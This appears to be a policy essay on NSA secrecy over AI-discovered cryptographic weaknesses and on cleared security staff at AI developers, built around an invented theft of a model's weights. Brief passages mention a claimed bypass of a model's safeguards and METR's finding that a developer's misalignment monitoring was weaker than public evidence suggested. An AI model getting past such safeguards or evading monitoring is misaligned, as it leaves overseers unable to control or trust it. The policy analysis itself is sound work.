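According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency a first look at any significant finding. It may also want limits on what commercial users can do with AI models in this field. The proposal makes most sense if much of this work is still outside the classification system, since anyone handling classified findings would already need a clearance.

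Classified information could still enter the work. For example, an NSA mathematician might answer an Anthropic researcher's unclassified question by saying that the agency had known about one of the weaknesses for years, or that a foreign service was close to finding it. That answer could be classified. If the researcher used it to improve the attack, the new result would incorporate government secrets, and the agency would have a stronger claim to control it. A small team working closely with the NSA would face this problem constantly. A government contract to study the weaknesses would also strengthen the agency's claim.

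The basis for the secrecy makes a practical difference to the people who know the secret:

| | If the findings are classified | If the companies agreed to a request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can allow publication | The responsible agency | The company, at some cost to its relations with the government |
| Who may work on them | Cleared people with a need to know, almost all of them US citizens | Anyone the company and the NSA have agreed on |
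| What an employee risks by talking | Prosecution and the loss of a clearance | Mainly dismissal or a lawsuit by the employer |
| How to object | A formal challenge, with deadlines and an appeals panel | No set procedure |

A change could hurt foreign researchers most. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work in a way that barred them from reading it. Since they would already know what the work contained, the rule would mainly stop them from continuing it or discussing it with colleagues.

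Companies may also find it hard to refuse an NSA request. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime." The June order doesn't authorize compulsory permits, so if his account is right, officials are either using some other power or relying on companies to comply.

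Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's task force on super intelligence. When the joint statement came out, he reminded the companies of their promise in the September accord to act responsibly. A voluntary promise can matter a good deal when the official citing it oversees the intelligence agencies.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while the findings were still secret. Its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before such a sale, became public in late October. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic still played down the danger in the filing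 and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

If Reuters' source has the dates right, Anthropic had already paused its cryptography research that month. The legal basis for the secrecy would then determine what it could tell investors. SEC rules would have required it to leave out anything classified. An informal request from the NSA would not have justified leaving information out, and Anthropic would have had to judge whether the findings or the pause were material.

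Investors could reasonably disagree about how much a pause in one area of mathematics matters. It might cost a company with many other products very little. But a buyer of the company's shares might care that an intelligence agency could halt a line of research by asking, especially if the agency could do the same to a new model.

### The case for keeping the findings secret

Publishing a method for attacking encryption would help anyone with enough computing power to use it. Even a hint can help, because a rival who knows which kind of mathematics has a weakness can stop searching elsewhere. For the same reason, security researchers often give a software maker time to repair a flaw before they publish it.

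Officials also feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress, according to VandeHei. The developers are responsible for their own security, so a pause left less to steal. VandeHei did not report whether the agencies gave the developers any intelligence about hackers who might be after the work. Such a warning could be one of the most useful things the NSA had to offer a company guarding these findings.

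In a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when." VandeHei also concluded that the cooperation looked like "smart, proactive thinking," despite his remark about secret regulation.

The main benefit of secrecy is time to replace vulnerable encryption, and there may not be enough of it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Most organizations will probably take longer. The NSA warned that some devices have encryption built into their hardware and may need to be replaced. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, Chinese developers could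 find the same weaknesses well before most organizations have moved.

Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Between the summer, when the developers reportedly told the agency, and December, when it told the public, organizations kept sending data that the new methods would have protected. They had already been advised to switch because of quantum computers, but the delay withheld the best argument for switching quickly. Officials could easily defend a short delay to prepare the warning, but they haven't publicly given a strong enough justification for a delay of several months.

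### The case against unpublished rules

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has similarly argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her approvingly in their joint statement, though both had reportedly paused their own research by then.

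Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause by early December, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is about two thirds of a 90-day lead. The comparison is rough, since the lead is an estimate for AI models in general and the pause affected only one kind of research, but it shows how quickly a pause observed by only one country can use up that country's advantage. The pause also kept some of the people best able to find further weaknesses from looking for them just as everyone was trying to decide what to replace.

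Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules than for the findings. The NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. A university group or small company that uses AI to study encryption can't tell whether it would have to report a discovery, or whether its foreign students could continue the work. Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA is protecting American encryption or preserving weaknesses for its own use. The agency has reasons to do either because it both makes and breaks codes.

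The US government last tried to restrict cryptography this severely in the 1990s, when it sought to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed. People could at least read many of those rules and argue about them. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, so there is little experience to show how the new proposals would work.

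The government could publish the rules without publishing the mathematics, as it already publishes its rules for classification. Those rules let a researcher with authorized access to a secret challenge its classification. A researcher whose employer has quietly agreed to a request from the NSA has no such right.

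## What would change if AI developers' security teams held clearances

If an intelligence agency saw a developer's model weights on a foreign server, it could tell the developer's cleared employees that day. The outcome would depend mostly on whether the developer's own records also showed the theft. No agency seems to have publicly reported finding stolen weights this way, so the case below is invented, with its events inferred from rules that already bind other companies.

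### The briefing

Larkfield AI is an invented American developer whose shares trade on the stock exchange. It sells access to a model called Heron, whose weights take up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Larkfield has no classified contracts, but the Department of Homeland Security has cleared two of its employees up to Secret: the head of security and an investigator on her team. On Monday, March 1, 2027, they go to an FBI office, where an official reads them this:

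> SECRET. On February 24 a server in Country C held what appear to be the weights of Larkfield's Heron model. A military laboratory runs the server. We do not know who took the weights, when they took them or whether they still have access to Larkfield's systems.

The agency has left out how it can see the server, because that is Top Secret.

### The first day

The most urgent job is keeping the evidence. Larkfield deletes its access logs after 90 days, so on March 1 the oldest date from December 1, and each night the company loses another day of logs. The head of security can order her staff to stop deleting them. Companies keep logs longer for many reasons, including lawsuits, so the order reveals little.

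The investigator can search the logs himself, since reading Larkfield's own records discloses nothing. He would look first for accounts that had read all of Heron's files. He still has to be careful, because some colleagues can see who searches the logs, and the thief might be one of them.

He can also help the agency check what it found. A file's digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and identical files have identical fingerprints. Heron's fingerprints belong to Larkfield, so he is allowed to give them to the agency. A match would confirm the theft, but the lack of one would prove little, because the laboratory may have converted the files to run on different chips, which changes the fingerprints but leaves the model working. The agency would probably classify the result either way.

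Sixty people at Larkfield can copy Heron's weights. If her job gives her the power, the head of security can withdraw access from all of them and make them reapply. This hides the reason better than singling anyone out, but it delays research, and the researchers will complain to a chief executive who doesn't know the reason either.

She may not tell the chief executive without the agency's permission. This matters most for whether to pause the training of Heron's successor, a decision only the chief executive can make. Larkfield saves a partly trained copy to the same storage every few hours, and if the thief still has access, those copies are at risk too. Pausing would leave $3 million worth of computing idle each day, and no chief executive would do that on a hunch. The agency could arrange a one-time read-in for the chief executive within a day or so, and the head of security should ask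 for one before she leaves the FBI office.

| Decision | If only the briefing shows the theft | If Larkfield's logs show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | The investigator, or uncleared staff who don't know the reason | Anyone Larkfield assigns |
| Revoke access to the weights | The head of security, without explaining why | The head of security, openly |
| Tell the chief executive | Only with the agency's permission | Anyone, immediately |
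| Warn other developers | The agency | Larkfield or the agency |
| Pause training | The chief executive, who may not know there is a reason to | The chief executive, on the evidence |

### The first week

The head of security asks an uncleared analyst to review every account that has read all of Heron's files since December 1. She had already planned a similar review for April, so the request does not look strange.

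Suppose the analyst finds that a testing team's account read every file on January 9 and sent two terabytes to a rented server over the next 11 days. The chief executive can hear this on Thursday, pause the training and hire outside investigators. Larkfield can also warn its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information about threats and weaknesses. Only Country C's role and the rest of what the agency said must stay secret.

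The logs might instead be ambiguous. The testing team reads every file each month before a round of tests, and Larkfield may never have recorded how much data left the team's machines. The analyst would then report nothing unusual. The head of security could truthfully say that Larkfield can't tell where the files went, and ask for money to record outgoing traffic. The chief executive might approve the money, but would be unlikely to stop training a model because of a gap in the records.

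The analyst might also find nothing because the thief acted before December, or never touched Larkfield's systems. Larkfield's cloud provider keeps copies of Heron to serve customers, so the only traces could be in the provider's logs. The head of security is not allowed to tell the provider what to look for, so the agency would need to brief someone there as well.

### Four months later

If the logs showed the theft, Larkfield has rebuilt its storage by July 1, and its customers and investors have probably known for months. If the logs showed nothing but the agency gave the chief executive a classified briefing, Larkfield may have paused training for a week in March and moved the weights to safer machines, calling it an upgrade. Without that briefing, it may have finished the new model on the old storage, and the thief may have that model too. With or without the briefing, most employees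 still believe that nobody else can run Heron, unless the agency has released something.

Larkfield can't get the weights back in any of these cases. The warning helps the company protect its next model. It also lets two people know that a foreign military may be running Heron without Larkfield's filters and monitoring.

The agency could have delivered the first warning without standing clearances, by reading in the head of security and the chief executive for a day. The clearances made it easier to meet at short notice and more than once, for example to discuss the fingerprints. But the secret reached only people who could investigate, because the chief executive, who could stop the training, had no clearance. A developer that wants clearances for an emergency like this should get one for its chief executive.

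An AI developer should apply for clearances well before it needs them, because they take months. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that the government should formally designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would extend federal threat intelligence to them. The designation could strengthen their case for places in the Homeland Security program, although the department can already admit people it selects.

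### Thefts that leave no trace

The best argument for briefing developers is that an agency may see a theft that the developers can't. A thief could send out Heron's weights at 10 gigabytes a day, hidden among ordinary traffic, and finish in 200 days. By then, Larkfield would have deleted more than half of the logs that might have shown the theft.

The tools for catching theft of model weights are still immature. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compared 126 recommended security measures with existing technical standards and found no detailed standards for several important ones, including monitoring what people and programs do with the weights. It also recommended work on devices that limit how fast data can leave, which would give security staff time to stop a theft in progress.

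A device like that would protect Larkfield whether or not any agency was watching Country C's server. An agency could warn Larkfield only if it looked at the right server and recognized the file, and nobody outside the agencies can estimate how often that would happen. The intelligence is still worth having, but a developer would be making a mistake if it spent its effort on clearances and neglected its own logs.

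### Employees whom foreign agencies target

A thief may find it easier to recruit one of the 60 people with access than to break in from outside. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that concern in Washington about insiders at AI companies was growing when the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that police arrested an OpenAI employee that autumn over a recording device the company had found in one of its San Francisco offices. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) that the case showed a need for tighter controls on what employees can access.

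OpenAI found the device on its own, so the case shows that insiders are a danger but not that secret briefings would help. An agency could help when the danger starts abroad. If it intercepted a message naming a Larkfield engineer as a recruitment target, the head of security could move him away from the weights or warn all 60 people about approaches from strangers.

She would have trouble treating him fairly. He may have done nothing, and may not know anyone is interested in him. She can't show him the evidence or ask for his side, and his manager will wonder why he has lost access. If agencies mostly name people with relatives in Country C, employees of one nationality could lose good jobs because of reports nobody at the company can check.

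Employment law causes a related problem. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that when a California employer uses certain outside background reports, the employee has a right to request a copy. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed agencies to offer AI companies help vetting staff. Under one arrangement the article suggests, the government would keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then not need anyone with a clearance, but the employee being vetted would be no better able to answer an accusation. It would be sensible to also let the employee appeal to an official who could read the file.

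### Deciding how much security to buy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection. The fourth should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. The fifth should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but it is much more expensive. A developer can't easily choose between these two without knowing how badly foreign governments want its weights, and intelligence agencies are well placed to find out.

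Assessments that would help executives make decisions may be the information developers get least of. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too few of them and too much technical detail, which companies can often get for themselves. The same report cites a 2019 survey of computer security staff in which only 15% to 18% named a government program as their main source of threat information.

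Clearing the security team doesn't fully solve this, because executives and directors approve the large budgets. An assessment for them may be easier to release than a technical tip. An agency could probably say publicly that "at least two governments have made stealing American model weights a top priority" without exposing a source. That statement could help Larkfield's security team get funding more than a secret report that only two employees may read.

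Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve developers' security:

| Approach | Their rating for security | Their rating for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low |

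Sharing intelligence through clearances belongs to the last approach. The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and the researchers also expect legal standards to burden companies the most. But if the ratings are right, a developer with a cleared security team and no outside inspections could still be quite easy to steal from. An inspector who noticed that Larkfield wasn't recording outgoing traffic could tell the chief executive without using any classified information.

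### Employees who couldn't hear the warning

There is no public figure for the share of AI developers' research staff who are not US citizens. The closest estimate, which Just Security takes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. This overstates the share who can't get clearances, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But even if only half of that group were ineligible, they would make up about a third of leading researchers.

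Larkfield can receive a briefing without clearing its researchers, but it may need their help to understand what it's told. The person who could tell whether a strange file was really Heron might be a Canadian engineer who designed its format. The investigator could ask her general questions about the format but couldn't show her what the agency had found.

In June 2026, a Commerce Department restriction suddenly forced Anthropic to divide its staff by nationality. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. On June 12 the department required a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this covered its own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality,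 so it switched off both models for all of them. It also barred its foreign employees from using the models. The government lifted the restriction on June 30 after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of work with the company.

Foreign employees therefore had no access to their employer's newest models for 18 days. There is no public information on how many people this affected or what work it stopped. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

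Anthropic also had to act without fully knowing the reason. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos' safeguards. But Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Larkfield's chief executive would be in much the same position if the head of security asked for a pause without explaining why.

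Clearing a few security employees would be much less disruptive than the June restriction, because everyone else could go on using the models. But the clearance rules are stricter in one way, because they exclude permanent residents, whom export law normally treats like citizens. The disruption would grow if the government began to classify ordinary details of how developers protect their weights, because engineers without clearances might then be unable to repair a storage system they had built.

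Just Security proposes vetting people according to what they can reach. Most employees would need only basic checks, while the few who can move raw weights would face close scrutiny of their foreign contacts, finances and conduct. Larkfield could apply this to all 60 people with access, including citizens. The vetting wouldn't allow those without clearances to hear a classified briefing, but it would reduce the pressure to use citizenship as a test of trust.

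### Laws that require developers to report incidents

Larkfield sells Heron in California, New York and the European Union, which have different rules on stolen weights:

| Rule | Must Larkfield report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Time to report a covered incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | 72 hours |
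| EU code of practice | Yes | Five days for stolen weights |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury," according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the bill's coverage, and a later California Legislature analysis lists a change that limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

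New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version required developers to report the "compromise or release of model weights" if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the amendments then brought the law close to California's. That suggests that in New York, as in California, developers now have to report a theft only if it causes injury. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, though, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

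The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a theft. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires those with the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

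If Larkfield has signed the code and its own logs show the theft, it can report what the logs contain. If its only evidence is the briefing, the head of security is not allowed to tell the AI Office, because the secrecy agreement makes no exception for foreign regulators. It is also unclear whether Larkfield is "aware" of the theft, just as it is unclear whether Bramley "knew" about its break-in.

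State regulators could be in the same position later. Suppose Country C used Heron in a cyberattack on a hospital, patients died, and only intercepted messages connected the attack to the stolen weights. Both state laws would then require a report, but Larkfield could not lawfully include the connection. A court would almost certainly put federal secrecy law ahead of the state deadlines. The penalties also favor keeping the secret. State fines for a first violation are at most $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and they fall on the company, while the head of security could go to prison for revealing the secret. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, but this would not help her because it does not authorize state officials to receive classified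 information.

One provision of New York's law might help. If "an unaffiliated third party" has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. A laboratory that steals Heron and retrains it could arguably count as such a party. Larkfield could then report the harm and truthfully state that it couldn't explain everything. This reading is untested, and the lawmakers were probably thinking of people who lawfully adapt a published model.

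The agency could avoid most of these conflicts by approving one sentence for regulators, such as "Larkfield has reason to believe that an unauthorized party holds a copy of Heron." American officials could also tell the AI Office themselves, since governments already have secure ways to exchange secrets. Securities law tells companies to leave classified information out of their filings and provides a procedure for doing so. Incident-reporting rules for AI would benefit from a similar provision.

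### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Some developers argue in published reports that their models are acceptably safe. Their argument usually depends partly on their ability to monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model that behaves badly. These safeguards don't restrain someone with a stolen copy. If Larkfield publishes a risk report in June 2027 and its writers don't know about the theft, the report could be badly wrong even though they wrote it in good faith.

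California lets a developer redact its required safety documents to protect national security, but the developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. That works only if the people preparing the document know there is something to redact. The people writing Larkfield's document would not know, so they would publish their mistaken claim in full. The head of security could suggest that they describe the company's defenses and remove any promise that nobody else has the weights.

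In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

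METR reached a less favorable view of the monitoring because it saw material that the public couldn't. Anthropic was free to share that material, but Larkfield could not share a classified briefing with a reviewer. The employees dealing with the reviewer might not know the briefing existed. The review could then make a false claim more convincing, because readers would assume that someone independent had checked it.

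### Employees who want to warn the public

The uncleared analyst who finds evidence in the logs that the weights were stolen owes confidentiality to Larkfield but not to the government. If Larkfield ignored the danger, laws such as SB 53 could protect the analyst for reporting it to the authorities. The head of security, who holds a clearance, would have much less freedom. She could complain to an inspector general or, with care, to a congressional committee, but she would commit a crime if she told a newspaper what the agency had said.

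An employee who accepts a clearance learns more but gives up some ability to warn the public. The clearance can also make them reluctant to discuss what they learned outside briefings. A cleared employee who concluded from Larkfield's own records that its storage was careless might hesitate to say so in public, in case someone later claimed that the opinion came from a briefing.

Developers should therefore keep the number of cleared employees small and leave out people whose job is to assess the company's safety claims in public. They should also avoid clearing everyone who understands how the company stores its weights. If all of Larkfield's senior security staff had clearances, there might be nobody who could discuss a theft freely with outsiders.

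### Comparing the remedies

Several changes could reduce these costs. None of them would solve every problem at Larkfield:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tearlines by default | The analyst, the cloud provider and other developers could search for the theft | A theft that left no trace would stay unproven |
| Indicators used without being seen | A provider could block known routes for sending out weights | Larkfield would not learn about a copy already taken |
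| A cleared board committee | Directors could judge an urgent request and question the chief executive | Investors, regulators and most employees would still not know |
| A time limit on secrecy | The public would normally learn of the theft eventually | The first months, and a danger to the source |
| A cleared outside reviewer | Someone independent could compare public claims with secret evidence | Readers would have to trust a conclusion without its reasons |

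Agencies should start with tearlines, because they help developers that have no cleared staff. Under the usual rules, threat reports should already include them. A stricter default would require a senior official to sign a refusal whenever a report about stolen weights went out without a tearline. For Larkfield, the tearline could read, "Check whether anyone has copied all of Heron's weights since November."

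Mitch and colleagues describe how such warnings could circulate:

1. Intelligence analysts write a tearline about a threat to AI developers.
2. One lead agency sends it to the developers' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the results, removes the developers' names and passes them to the analysts.
5. The developers that found traces receive more details.

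This would work well if Larkfield found evidence of the theft in its logs. If it found none, it would report that and might get no further details, although it was the victim. The analysts should therefore also follow up with any developer that their own intelligence identifies.

Indicators that defenders can use without seeing them work best against a theft in progress. If the cloud provider's equipment held the address of the thief's rented server, it could cut off the upload after a few gigabytes, and a fraction of the weights may be useless without the rest. A government team that tests defenses by imitating foreign hackers could have a broader effect. Mitch and colleagues note that some of these teams use classified intelligence to choose their methods. The team could show Larkfield how it copied the weights without always explaining why it chose that method. Larkfield could then fix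 the weakness openly. But such teams are short of staff, and developers may not want officials looking through their networks.

A cleared board committee would help if the chief executive had heard the warning and done too little. It would be little use on March 1 unless its members could meet that week in an approved room. Having one also wouldn't justify silence toward anyone outside the company.

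A time limit would require officials to separate the fact that a foreign laboratory has Heron from how the agency found out. Congress could give the agency 120 days, the usual maximum for delaying a securities report, to release that fact or explain its refusal in writing to the intelligence committees. How the agency found out could stay secret for decades, but releasing the fact may give it away. If only five people can log in to the server, Country C would know where to look once the theft became public. Agencies would therefore often ask for extensions, perhaps most often in the cases that matter most to the public. The limit would still prevent a secret from lasting only because nobody had reconsidered it.

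The outside reviewer would need a clearance, access to Larkfield's records and the agency's permission to combine those records with classified information. LawAI has proposed a reserve of AI specialists whom the government would clear before a crisis, and some of these specialists could do this work. But an agency that disliked a reviewer's conclusions might stop inviting that reviewer to briefings, so someone outside the agency should choose the reviewers and set their terms.

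The reviewer must also avoid revealing the secret through the verdict. If a reviewer approved Larkfield's risk reports every quarter and then refused in June 2027, readers would guess that something had happened since March. The reviewer could instead ask Larkfield to remove any claim the secret evidence contradicted, and apply the same limits to every developer's reports. Readers would be less likely to believe something false, but they still wouldn't know that a foreign military had the model.
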